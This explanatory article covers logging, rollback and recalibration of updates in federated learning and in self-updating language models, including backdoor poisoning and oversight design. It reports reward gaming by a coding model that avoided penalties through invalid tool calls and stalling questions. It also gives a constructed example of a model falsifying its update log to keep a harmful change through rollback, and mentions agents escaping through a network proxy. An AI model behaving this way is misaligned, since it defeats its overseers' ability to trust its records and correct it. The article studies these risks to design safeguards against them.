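# Update logging and rollback in federated learning, and what carries over to models that update themselves

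## Federated learning and models that change their own weights

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. A central server sends the current model to a set of phones, hospitals or other participants. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server combines these changes into a new model and repeats the process. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. People type passwords and private messages into their phones, and they wanted a model to learn from such text without anyone uploading it.

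In federated learning, every change to the model reaches the server as a separate update from a particular client. A server that keeps these updates can search them for a harmful one, go back to a model from before it arrived, or estimate what the model would have been without it. More recently, researchers have built language models that produce changes to their own weights, and anyone who runs such a model may also need to find and undo a bad change.

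### One round, step by step

The participants are *clients*, one exchange between them and the server is a *round*, and the shared model on the server is the *global model*. An *update* is the difference between a model's weights after a piece of training and its weights before. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the available clients at random and sends each of them the global model.
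2. Each client trains that model on its own examples, usually in several passes.
3. Each client sends back its update, along with the number of examples behind it.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model and begins the next round from the result.

The averaging rule, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, weights each client by its amount of data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

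Here $w_t$ is the global model at round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that client, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. (In the original pseudocode the clients return whole sets of weights instead of differences. Since they all start from the same $w_t$, the result is identical.)

The common starting point also affects whether averaging works. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 examples. When both networks started from the same random weights, averaging their trained weights produced a model that did better on the full training set than either network alone. When they started from different random weights, averaging produced a bad model.

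Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 1.00, and three clients train it: A with 100 examples, B with 300 and C with 600. Local training moves the weight to 3.30 on A, 1.50 on B and 1.20 on C, so the updates are +2.30, +0.50 and +0.20. Their average, weighted by number of examples, is 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50, so the new global weight is 1.50.

Client A holds a tenth of the data but accounts for 0.23 of that 0.50, almost half. FedAvg fixes the weight of each client's update but does not limit its size. McMahan and colleagues knew that a deployed system would receive corrupted updates but left the problem outside their study.

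### Why anyone would remove a contribution later

One reason to remove a client's contribution is a request for deletion. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for instance when they withdraw consent, and California has a similar rule. Erasing the raw data doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, and it doesn't help much if the client stops taking part. In experiments reported in *Federated Unlearning* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for removing contributions, global models did significantly better on data from clients that had taken part, and the advantage faded very slowly after those clients left. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the server sends the merged model to every client after each round, so the other clients continue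 training on top of the departed client's contribution.

The other reason is that a client turns out to have sent a *poisoned update*, one that harms the model, either deliberately or because the client had bad data. Some poisoned updates lower the model's overall accuracy. Others plant a *backdoor*, unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a keyboard model with a backdoor might suggest sensible words until the user types a specific phrase, then suggest the address of a fraudulent website. An operator who tests the model on ordinary examples has a fair chance of noticing a general loss of accuracy, but won't detect a well-made backdoor this way because it doesn't change the test score.

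Deleting a client's contribution and recovering from poisoning are different tasks. The server knows which client asked for deletion, and the contribution was probably harmless, so the task is to remove every trace of it. After poisoning, the server usually has to find the culprit first, and then the main goal is to get rid of the bad behaviour. The usual standard for deletion is the *retrained reference*, the model that training would have produced without the unwanted contribution. Producing that model is often impossible because many of the old clients have gone offline or left, and where it is possible, it takes as much work as the original training. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that take less work. Many of these rely on stored updates, even though McMahan and colleagues had written that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral".

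### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Most language models keep the same weights from release to retirement. A *self-updating model* is a deployed model that changes its own weights, either by writing its own training data or by editing the weights directly. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that edits its weights directly. Earlier systems often used a separate component to produce the changes. *Generative Adapter* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024), for example, trained an additional network to turn new text into weight changes for a frozen language model.

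*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model helps direct its own training through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model receives something new, such as a passage of text, and writes a *self-edit*, which contains training examples, settings for its own training, or both. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the model's weights. To reduce computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The outer loop tests the changed model on a task related to the new material. A self-edit that improves the result gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. The model then trains on its successful self-edits so that it will write more like them. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The researchers also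 tried two more elaborate forms and found them unstable.

The reward for a self-edit depends on the model's weights at the time, which is directly relevant to undoing updates. Zweiger and colleagues point out that rewards from an older version of the model may no longer fit the current one, so they sampled new self-edits from the current model at each stage instead of reusing old ones.

They tested SEAL in two settings. In one, the model had to absorb facts from SQuAD, a standard collection of passages with questions attached, and then answer the questions without seeing the passage. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Its self-edits were lists of implications of the passage, and it went through two rounds of reinforcement learning on 50 passages each. The percentages of correct answers were as follows, for a single passage and for 200 passages in one training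 run:

| Training text | 1 passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The paper's appendix complicates the comparison with GPT-4.1 that drew attention. When the researchers told the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4% without reinforcement learning, which is higher than SEAL's headline figure. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then raised the score to 55.6%. Reinforcement learning therefore helps, but a better instruction raised the score by about as much.

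The other experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning in which a solver must work out a rule from a few example grids. Each self-edit was a list of training settings: which variations of the examples to train on, the learning rate, and the number of passes. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before it. The model solved none of the puzzles when it saw the examples but did not update its weights. These numbers come from eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% means 29 out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that a 1-billion-weight model could solve with the best hand-made settings, which is why those settings scored 100%. The result shows that a small model can learn to configure its own training in a favourable case, but it is weak evidence about ARC in general.

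Both settings test self-edits individually or in a single batch, whereas a deployed model would make them one after another. Zweiger and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment, in which the model made a new self-edit after each of eight passages. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as the edits accumulated, but did not collapse completely. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, and SEAL's reward did nothing to discourage it.

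The method also has practical limits. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and one round of reinforcement learning on passages needed 750 separate fine-tuning runs. Every passage came with questions and reference answers, which a model in ordinary use would rarely have.

### What others have built on it

Much of the follow-up work concerns forgetting. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) took SEAL's code and added a check before each merge, which scales down or rejects any update that erases too much earlier knowledge. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name which of its own layers should change for each new passage, with a reward that penalised forgetting.

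Wang and colleagues also ran a much longer test, with 100 passages in sequence. Their version of SEAL for this setting answered 13.70% of questions correctly just after each update, but only 1.30% of the questions on earlier passages once the stream had ended. Their own method reached 35.40% and 20.46%. The same model scored 28.17% with no updates, so even the better method left it answering fewer questions about this material correctly than it had at the start. Accuracy declined gradually over eight edits in the original paper, but fell almost to zero over 100 in this one. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments differ in model and set-up and Wang and colleagues built the SEAL baseline themselves. Still, it suggests that a long run of individually reasonable updates can do as much damage as a poisoned one.

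Two other papers examine the quality of self-written training data. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the model also writes the instructions for its self-edits. Its best result was 45.1%, against 50.3% with the best human-written instruction, and the instructions it proposed soon became nearly alike. *SPA* (2026) compares SEAL with a simpler method that generates synthetic text without any reward from the test questions. SEAL did better when there was little synthetic text, but at 120 million tokens (word fragments) the simpler method reached 91.27% on SQuAD and SEAL 74.23%. SEAL is no longer the strongest way to put facts into a model, but it remains the clearest worked example of a model that supplies its own updates.

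### Three ways to undo an update

*Rollback* restores a stored earlier version of the model and discards every update made since. *Recalibration* removes one update and corrects the later stored updates to fit a model that never received the removed one. *Replay* repeats the recorded training from an earlier version without the unwanted data.

The one-weight model shows how they differ. Suppose local training always moves the weight halfway to the value that best fits the client's data, which is 5.60 for A, 2.00 for B and 1.40 for C. This rule gives the first-round updates. In the second round the clients start from 1.50, their updates are +2.05, +0.25 and −0.05, and the global weight rises to 1.75. The operator then learns that A was malicious.

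| What the operator does | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.75 |
| Rollback to the model before round 1 | 1.00 |
| Delete A's updates and average the stored updates of B and C again | 1.35 |
| Recalibration with exact corrections | 1.45 |
| Replay both rounds with B and C only | 1.45 |

Rollback removes A's updates but also discards everything B and C contributed. Deleting only A's updates misses the retrained reference of 1.45, because B and C computed their second updates from a model that A had already pulled upwards. Part of what they sent was a correction for A, which is no longer needed once A's updates are gone. This dependence of each update on earlier ones is called *forward coupling*. Recalibration adds the missing 0.10 to each of the two later updates. The operator can calculate this correction easily in the toy model but can only estimate it in a real network. Replay needs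 no estimate, but it requires B and C to return with their data, and Liu and colleagues list recalling past clients among the field's main difficulties.

A self-updating model also has forward coupling, probably of a stronger kind. In the toy case, the data on B and C stay the same whether or not A takes part, but in SEAL the model generates its own training text, so an earlier update can change the text used for every later one. Wang and colleagues build their training method around the similar fact that each update they accept changes the model that selects the next one.

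There is very little direct evidence about which federated techniques still work when the model itself is the source of the updates. The experiments on SEAL and the two methods against forgetting measured how well models learn and how much they forget, but did not include planting a harmful update and then trying to remove it. The techniques come from federated learning, where researchers have tested them mostly on small image classifiers. Whether they carry over depends largely on whether the conditions of those tests also hold for a model that trains itself.

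## Who acts as client and who as server when a model updates itself

The federated methods for finding and removing a bad contribution rest on four premises:

1. There are many contributors, and most of them are sound.
2. The server can trace each update to the contributor that sent it.
3. The party that combines the updates and keeps the record is honest, and separate from the contributors.
4. The remaining contributors still hold their data and can compute again when the server asks.

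*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) relies on all four to rebuild a poisoned global model. The server stores every global model and every client's update, takes a list of malicious clients from whatever detection method it has, and estimates what the remaining clients would have sent if the malicious ones had not taken part. Errors in the estimates add up, so in some rounds the server requests exact updates from the remaining clients.

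The paper assumes an honest server in its threat model, the part of a security paper that sets out what the attacker can do. The attacker controls some clients "but does not compromise the server". *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same threat model for Crab, a recovery method that needs less storage, and also assumes "an honest server".

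Both papers assume, in one short sentence, that the attacker can't write to the server's record. Cao and colleagues give their attacker almost every other advantage, including knowledge of every client's training data and updates and of the rule the server uses to combine them. The assumption matters because FedRecover starts each of its estimates from a stored update, so anyone able to edit the stored updates could steer the recovered model.

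The premise about numbers also requires more than a simple majority of sound clients. In one of the FedRecover experiments, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time, even though the server used a rule meant to resist such attacks. The rule drops the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging.

### Proposing, selecting and committing

To see whether these premises hold for a self-updating model, it helps to split an update into steps and ask who carries out each one. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey covering 683 papers, provide such a split. Their subject is agents, meaning language models that use tools to carry out tasks, and they count changes to an agent's memory or saved procedures as well as changes to its weights. After the agent has acted and received feedback, three things happen:

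$$\Delta_t = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{A}_t, \tau_t, f_t, \mathcal{E}_{t+1}), \qquad \delta_t^{\star} \sim \pi_t^{\text{evo}}(\cdot \mid \Delta_t, \hat{u}_t, c_t), \qquad \mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}_t, \delta_t^{\star})$$

The left-hand formula is the proposal, which turns the current agent $\mathcal{A}_t$, the record of its actions $\tau_t$, the feedback $f_t$ and the state of its surroundings $\mathcal{E}_{t+1}$ into a set of candidate changes, $\Delta_t$. The middle formula is selection, which picks one candidate $\delta_t^{\star}$, or none, using an estimate of usefulness $\hat{u}_t$ and a condition $c_t$ that stands for permission. The last formula is commitment, which applies, revises, ignores or quarantines the chosen change.

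The survey deliberately separates whether a change is useful from whether it is permitted. Success on one task is evidence that a change was useful there, but little evidence about whether it should shape every later task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a proposed version of an agent from the adopted one, and if the proposal is rejected, the agent stays as it was. The paper also ranks changes by depth. A saved note is easy to inspect and delete, whereas a change to the weights can affect many more decisions and is harder to attribute or reverse. Practical coding products mostly use the shallower kinds of change, which helps explain why few documented systems are available to examine here.

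In federated learning, the clients propose updates, and the server selects among them and commits those it selects. In plain FedAvg the server selects every update it receives, but it could refuse one, and no client could overrule it. The survey's formulas don't specify who runs each step, and this differs between a fleet, a single lineage and a model that its developer trains continuously.

### A developer training one model on many users' interactions

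*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates its commercial coding model, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor serves the current version, collects billions of tokens of user interactions and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and deploys it if there are no significant regressions.

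Cursor is separate from both the users and the model, so the assumption of a separate record-keeper holds as well here as in federated learning. Tracing each user's contribution is harder, because users send conversations rather than updates and one training step mixes many of them. Cursor could record which conversations went into which version, but no user's contribution exists as a separate weight change that someone could later subtract.

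Jackson and colleagues report two faults in Composer's training that had nothing to do with bad users. At first the training pipeline threw away examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks where it was likely to fail, and avoided the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward. Having many users, most of them presumably honest, protects a system against a few dishonest ones, but much less so when the model influences what all of them are responding to.

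The developer can redo the computation only in a limited sense. If it keeps the interactions, it doesn't need to ask anybody for them. But users were reacting to what a particular version of Composer wrote, and a version without the unwanted update would have written something else. Retraining on old conversations therefore means using data from a different version, which Jackson and colleagues write adds difficulty and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They value the short cycle because it keeps the training data close to what the current model produces.

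Some robot projects belong here too, although they use the term "fleet". In *Learning While Deploying* (2026) and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the latter with up to 96 robots, the robots pool their experience to train one shared policy, the model that controls their actions. They do not each train a copy and send back a weight change, so their operators have the same tracing problem as Cursor.

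### A fleet whose updates are merged

The arrangement closest to federated learning is a fleet in the stricter sense, where many copies update separately before someone merges the results. There seems to be no public description of a deployed product that works this way. The best documented example is a research simulation in *Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

Each client in Fed-SE is an agent with its own private environment, such as a maze, a web shop or the word game Wordle. The agent attempts tasks and adds its successful attempts to a store of earlier successes. It then trains LoRA weights on that store and sends them to a server, which averages the clients' weights and returns the result to all clients. The test ran for 20 rounds in five environments, using a language model with 7 billion parameters.

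Most of the premises carry over. Each contribution arrives separately from a known client, and the server is a distinct party that no client can write to. Clients keep their past successes, so the server can have them train again, and in a simulation they can also attempt the tasks again. Repeating tasks is harder in real environments. The stored attempts also have the same defect as Cursor's old conversations, because they came from agents running earlier merged models.

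The premise about sound contributors is doubtful, because every client starts each round from the same merged weights, so all copies can share an error. When each client has a different environment, an unusual update may also just come from the agent in the maze. Much of the quality control happens on the client, and when the researchers let failed attempts into the training data, the overall success rate fell from 66.1% to 40.5%. The server never sees the attempts themselves, so even an honest server can have little to check an update against. *Federation over Harness* (2026), which has agents share written reflections instead of weights, notes that central validation becomes impractical where agents work on private or unlabelled tasks.

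### A single lineage

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a single lineage, though its tests were simulated. The system is an assistant that serves one user and learns from its work. After failures, a language model writes short instructions for the assistant to follow in future. Records of successful work accumulate in a buffer, and when there are enough, a cloud service trains the assistant's weights, with a separate model scoring its performance. Training runs when the user is asleep, has been away from the keyboard for 30 minutes or has a meeting on the calendar. The service then swaps in the new weights. The published algorithm has no test between training and the swap.

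On the 30-day part of a benchmark of simulated workdays, the full system raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, a large language model, from 21.4% to 40.6%. Weight training made the assistant much better at tasks that required it to produce correct files, but slightly worse at multiple-choice questions. The owner of an assistant that changes overnight in this way might want to restore the previous day's version.

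A model that updates itself has only one contributor. Forward coupling means that the past updates in its lineage can't be treated as independent contributors. If the tenth update introduces an error, the next ninety may all share it.

Tracing a problem to one update in the sequence shows when the weights changed, but the problem may have begun with an earlier update. For example, the fortieth update may be harmful only because the twelfth changed how the assistant collects its training data.

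Nobody can redo the old computation, either. The user won't repeat last month's work for the assistant's benefit, and MetaClaw discards some of the data a repetition would need. Whenever the written instructions change, it clears the records collected under the older ones from its training buffer. Xia and colleagues have good reason to do this, since rewards earned under old instructions would mislead the training. An operator who wants to repeat an old update would need to archive those records separately.

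The table compares the three arrangements. None of the papers on these systems describes an attempt to recover from a harmful weight update, so the entries are inferences from how the systems work.

| Premise | Single lineage | Merged fleet | Developer training on users' interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many contributors, most of them sound | No; each update builds on the last | Partly; many copies, but they share a starting point | Yes, but the model influences what all users respond to |
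| Each update traceable to its contributor | To a place in the sequence, not always to the cause | Yes | Only to a batch of interactions |
| Honest record-keeper, separate from the contributors | Only if the model cannot write to the log or the tests | Yes, though the server may be unable to check much | Yes |
| Contributors can compute again | No | Largely, if copies keep their data | The developer can retrain, but users cannot respond afresh |

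### When the model can write to its own record

The single lineage is hardest to handle when one system proposes the update, supplies the evidence for it and can write to the log. MetaClaw doesn't combine all these roles, because its scoring and training run outside the assistant. The experiments by Fan and colleagues, in which a language model edits its own weights, come closer to having the model supply the evidence for its own update.

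In the basic set-up, the model alone chose which practice problems to test an edit on and whether to submit it. A model with 9 billion weights ran 18 tests and then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested only on problems that the unedited model got wrong, so the tests could not show a drop in accuracy. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything, and a poor choice of test problems was enough to cause the failure.

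Fan and colleagues also ran a stricter set-up, in which the surrounding software tests each edit once on reserved problems that the model can neither read nor use, but the model still makes the final decision. In eight sessions, a 27-billion-weight model withdrew five times and submitted three edits, the best of which raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but the 9-billion-weight model was not used in these sessions, so they don't show that a reserved test would have stopped its edit. Each session also began from the original weights, so the experiment did not build a real chain of updates.

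A model that can write to its own update log can also change the entries so that the log passes a check but gives the wrong weight in a rollback. Suppose a model with a single weight starts at 1.00 and makes three updates of +0.20, +0.50 and +0.05, which bring it to 1.75. The +0.50 was harmful. An operator can check the log by adding its entries to the starting weight and comparing the total with the model's current weight. If the model has changed the entries to +0.60, +0.10 and +0.05, the total is still 1.75 and the check passes. But an operator who uses the log to return to the point before the second update gets 1.60 instead of 1.20, which keeps four-fifths of the harmful change.

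This is a constructed example, and an accident would be unlikely to leave the total intact. But accidents can do simpler damage, such as when an agent with disk access deletes old files to free up space. Saving copies of the weights where the model can't reach them would help in both cases. In this example, a copy saved after the first update would have exposed the false entry at once.

To restore the assumption of an honest, separate record-keeper, the model should therefore only propose updates, while other components select, commit and log them. The training service writes each update to a log that the model cannot change, before the new weights go into use. A separate process tests the update on problems the model cannot see, records the scores and decides whether to accept it. If it reaches no decision, the old weights stay. In the basic set-up of Fan and colleagues, the default was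 the opposite, and whatever edit was on disk when time ran out counted as submitted. Separating these roles need not take much extra work. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a system that trains a personal agent from its user's replies, already runs the judge, the trainer and the serving model as separate components, and an operator could give each one different permissions.

The permissions have to work in practice. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a proxy meant only for fetching software packages. No agent rewrote its own weights, but the boundary that failed was the kind that would protect a log.

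Even a tamper-proof log will record bad updates. Cursor controlled its own reward code and tests, and Composer still found ways to skew the training data. The tests can also change. The same survey cites a system whose evaluator evolves together with the agent, and notes that a complete list of committed updates could then fail to reveal gradual drift, because the standard for accepting them may have changed too.

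Even with a protected log, the operator of a single lineage has no other contributors to compare a suspicious update with or to get a clean one from. The current model is a poor source for a replacement because the suspicious update has already changed it. An earlier saved version could compute a replacement, but only if somebody kept the experience that the assistant had at the time.

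## What an update log records, and what federated servers keep

How much an operator can undo depends on what was stored at the time of the updates. An *update log* is a record of past updates, or of enough information to reproduce them. Most research on federated recovery assumes that the server keeps a detailed log. The companies that run federated learning on phones say they keep much less, mainly for privacy.

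### What each kind of log makes possible

The most detailed log, the kind FedRecover uses, contains every client's update from every round and all the global models. With it, the server can compare clients, return to any round, subtract one client's updates or recalibrate later updates, but replay would still require the clients' data.

A server can save space by storing updates from only some rounds. FedEraser, an earlier removal method that Jiang and colleagues compare with Crab, stores them at fixed intervals, such as every second round. Recalibration then uses only the stored rounds. A client that took part only in the other rounds leaves no update to inspect.

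Crab chooses what to keep. The server holds every update in a temporary buffer until the model's loss (its error on the training data) has fallen by 10%. From that stretch it keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model's predictions changed most. Within each of those rounds it keeps the 70% of clients whose updates point most nearly in the same direction as the combined update. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

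$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta \rangle}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$ and $\Delta$ is the combined update of the round.

These rules are better suited to rebuilding a model than to investigating an attack. The score measures an update's direction and ignores its size, so a malicious client whose updates never qualified for storage can still have had more than a negligible effect, contrary to what Jiang and colleagues argue. Suppose 99 of 100 equally weighted clients send identical updates, and the last client sends one ten times as long, at right angles to the others. The last client's update scores about 0.10 and the others score about 0.99, so Crab would discard the update an investigator would most want to see.

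The operator can instead store only the combined model after each round. In the one-weight example, that log would contain 1.00, 1.50 and 1.75. The operator can return to any of these values and can subtract to find that the first round added 0.50, but the log doesn't show that client A supplied 0.23 of it.

A *recipe log* records data identifiers, their order, random seeds and learning rates, but not the weight changes. It takes little space and permits replay if the data still exist, but phones often no longer have the data, and there may be no other copy. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe Google's production system and recommend that apps delete old training examples after a set time. Apple's system, which Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, can delete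 examples after a number of days or overwrite the oldest ones.

Some logs let an auditor verify what happened but don't let the operator undo it. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, treats training as an append-only record of which updates arrived, which ones the server admitted, how it combined them and which model resulted. If the system hides individual updates for privacy, the record may hold only *commitments*, short codes that fix the content of an update without revealing it. An auditor can later check an update against its commitment to see whether it is the original. In the earlier example of a falsified log, commitments made at the time would have exposed the altered entries. But nobody can reconstruct an update from its commitment, so an operator who kept only commitments can't subtract the update from the model.

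### How much space a log takes

The size of a full log is the number of clients per round, times the number of rounds, times the number of parameters, times the bytes per parameter:

$$S = C \times T \times M \times b$$

With 100 clients, 2,000 rounds and 1 million parameters of 4 bytes each, storing every client's update from every round takes 800 GB. Crab keeps 42% of that (0.6 × 0.7).

| What the server keeps | Storage | What the operator can do later |
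|---|---|---|
| Every client's update in every round | 800 GB | Compare clients, subtract or recalibrate updates, roll back |
| Every client's update in every second round | 400 GB | The same, but only for the stored rounds |
| Crab's selection | 336 GB | Recalibrate the stored updates, roll back to a stored round |
| Combined models only | 8 GB | Roll back |
| Recipe log, at 1,000 bytes per update | 0.2 GB | Replay, if the data still exist |

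The figures for clients' updates leave out the global models, which add up to 8 GB. Crab also needs room for its buffer. If the loss falls by 90% over training, it passes through 21 complete stretches, each a 10% drop from the loss at the start of that stretch. An average stretch then covers about 95 rounds, or 38 GB of updates, and later ones are usually longer because the loss falls more slowly. Jiang and colleagues tested Crab with 20 clients and 40 rounds, so their experiments provide little evidence about storage at this scale.

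Disk space is probably not the main obstacle to keeping a full log. Bonawitz and colleagues report that Google trained a next-word prediction model for Gboard, its phone keyboard, in 3,000 rounds with 1.5 million users. The model had 1.4 million parameters. If each user contributed one update at 4 bytes per parameter, the log would take 8.4 TB, which fits on one large hard drive.

For a single lineage, $C$ is 1, but the model may be much larger. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, a full update takes 16 GB, and one update a day takes 5.84 TB a year. If each day's training changes only an 80 MB LoRA adapter, a year of updates takes 29.2 GB. In a lineage, saving every version of the model also preserves the updates, because subtracting one day's version from the next gives the update, apart from rounding. Federated servers can't recover individual clients' updates this way.

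### What Google and Apple store

Google designed its federated server to keep no log of individual updates. The server adds up updates in memory as they arrive and writes nothing about a round to permanent storage until it has combined them all. Bonawitz and colleagues say that avoiding storage makes the system faster and that attackers inside the data centre can't target logs of each device's updates "because no such logs exist". When a round closes, the server stores the combined model with its round number. The 2019 design therefore supports rollback, and a failed round restarts from the last stored result.

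Individual updates are sensitive even though they contain no raw text. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) warn in *Confidential Federated Computations* that a dishonest operator who logged these updates could learn a lot about the people whose data produced them.

Phones also take part anonymously. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google's service checks that a device is genuine using a token that contains no device identifier, and it discards network addresses before it combines the updates. So even someone who stored the updates would have trouble telling which ones came from the same phone in different rounds, and FedRecover needs that information to remove a client.

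*Secure aggregation*, which was optional in the 2019 system, prevents the server from seeing an individual update even in memory. In the usual form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the first round of the one-weight example, the updates, each multiplied by its client's number of examples, are 230, 150 and 120. Suppose A and B agree on 700, A and C on −310, and B and C on 95.

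| Client | True value | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 230 | +700 − 310 | 620 |
| B | 150 | −700 + 95 | −455 |
| C | 120 | +310 − 95 | 335 |
| Total | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The server divides 500 by the 1,000 examples and gets 0.50, as before, but learns nothing useful from the separate messages. The full protocol has extra steps that let the server compute the total even when some phones drop out.

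The protocol's work grows with the square of the number of clients, which limited Google to a few hundred at a time. For larger rounds, the server ran the protocol in groups and then added up the group totals without it. A log could hold at most those group totals. An operator who found a poisoned total could drop the whole group but couldn't tell which phone was responsible.

The policy against logging also covers models that don't use secure aggregation. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* states that Google's service "does not log or grant access to unaggregated model updates". Authorised engineers can see the combined model after each round. In June 2023 Google launched its first language model to combine secure aggregation with *differential privacy*, which limits how much each person's contribution can affect the model and adds random noise. This is meant to make the model statistically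 hard to tell apart from one trained without that person.

That aim is close to the retrained reference, so a service with a strong guarantee has less need of a log to honour a deletion request. The guarantee is a poorer substitute for a log after poisoning, because it applies to one user at a time and weakens quickly when many malicious clients work together.

Apple's system initially stored more than Google's. Apple built it to evaluate and tune software on phones, for example by trying different settings for news recommendations. Each phone returned scores for the settings it had tried, and the server kept every device's results in a central database and regularly deleted old ones. Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes more to an attacker than Google's approach, but they considered the risk less pressing because a few scores reveal much less than an update with a value for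 every weight.

In Apple's federated learning system, each phone adds noise to its model update and encrypts it with a key for that training round. The central database stores the encrypted updates until enough have arrived. A separate service, which holds the decryption key only temporarily, then combines them in memory. Once that key is gone, a copy of the database doesn't help remove a client's contribution from the model.

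### Stored updates that the operator cannot reuse

Google has since designed a system that stores individual updates before combining them but restricts what anyone can do with them. It relies on *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a computer meant to keep their contents secret even from the machine's operator. Outsiders can also verify which program is running in them.

In the design by Eichner and colleagues, a phone encrypts its update and attaches a policy that lists the permitted processing steps and how often each may use the data. A program called the ledger runs in a protected environment and releases the decryption keys only to those steps. After a set time, the ledger destroys the keys, which makes the stored updates unreadable.

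For a while, this server holds something like a full log. But Eichner and colleagues treat rollback and replay as attacks. They use the terms for returning the server software to an earlier state and feeding it the same data again, not for restoring old model weights, but their objection also applies to recovery. Someone who could repeat a computation with fresh noise could average the noise away. If the noise stayed the same, an operator could run the computation once with a person's data and once without, then subtract one result from the other. In the one-weight example, the two totals would be 500 and 270, and the difference of 230 is exactly what client A sent.

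An operator who rebuilds a model without one client, and still has the original, can make the same comparison. A policy could in principle permit a recovery run in advance, but the privacy calculation would have to cover both runs, and the recovery would have to happen before the keys expired.

Google uses Rekor, an append-only log run by an independent non-profit, to publish signatures for the ledger program and the policies. Phones can check for the entry before they upload anything, and outsiders can look up which programs are permitted to process the data. Auditors can use Rekor to check the rules, but it holds no updates, so it doesn't help an operator repair a model.

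Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that Gboard uses this technique in production. Phones upload typed words that are missing from the dictionary, and the server picks out the common ones. In two days, the server found 3,600 missing Indonesian words. This process counts words rather than training a model. In March 2025, Google expected to extend the technique to model training "soon".

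Later announcements also concern analysis. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes the same restrictions for data about how people use AI features, and Google slides that USENIX published in 2026 show the system sorting transcripts from Pixel Recorder, a voice-recording app. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Google Research — Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), the latest version adds encryption that lets the server recover only the total, even inside the protected environment. Google added the encryption because researchers keep finding ways to extract information from such environments. The first named use of this version is measuring how well Android's on-device safety tools work.

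The assumption that servers store updates therefore fits research much better than deployed systems, at least on phones. The training systems that Google and Apple have described keep combined models, and hold individual updates only in memory or, in Apple's case, temporarily in encrypted form. An operator could roll back a model trained this way but would not have the individual updates needed for recalibration. This evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), which discusses production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, lists checking servers' privacy guarantees as a remaining challenge.

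Hospitals or banks that train a model together may well keep more. They are few and know one another, so a full log is easier to organise. Rizzini and colleagues also point out that accuracy figures don't help organisations that distrust each other settle a dispute, and that under EU law these organisations must show that the training followed their declared policies.

### When the updates come from users' conversations

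The privacy reason for discarding updates no longer applies when a self-updating model learns from material that isn't private. If it trains on public documents or on practice problems it has written itself, the operator can keep every update and the text that produced it. The SEAL experiments on SQuAD, for example, used public passages.

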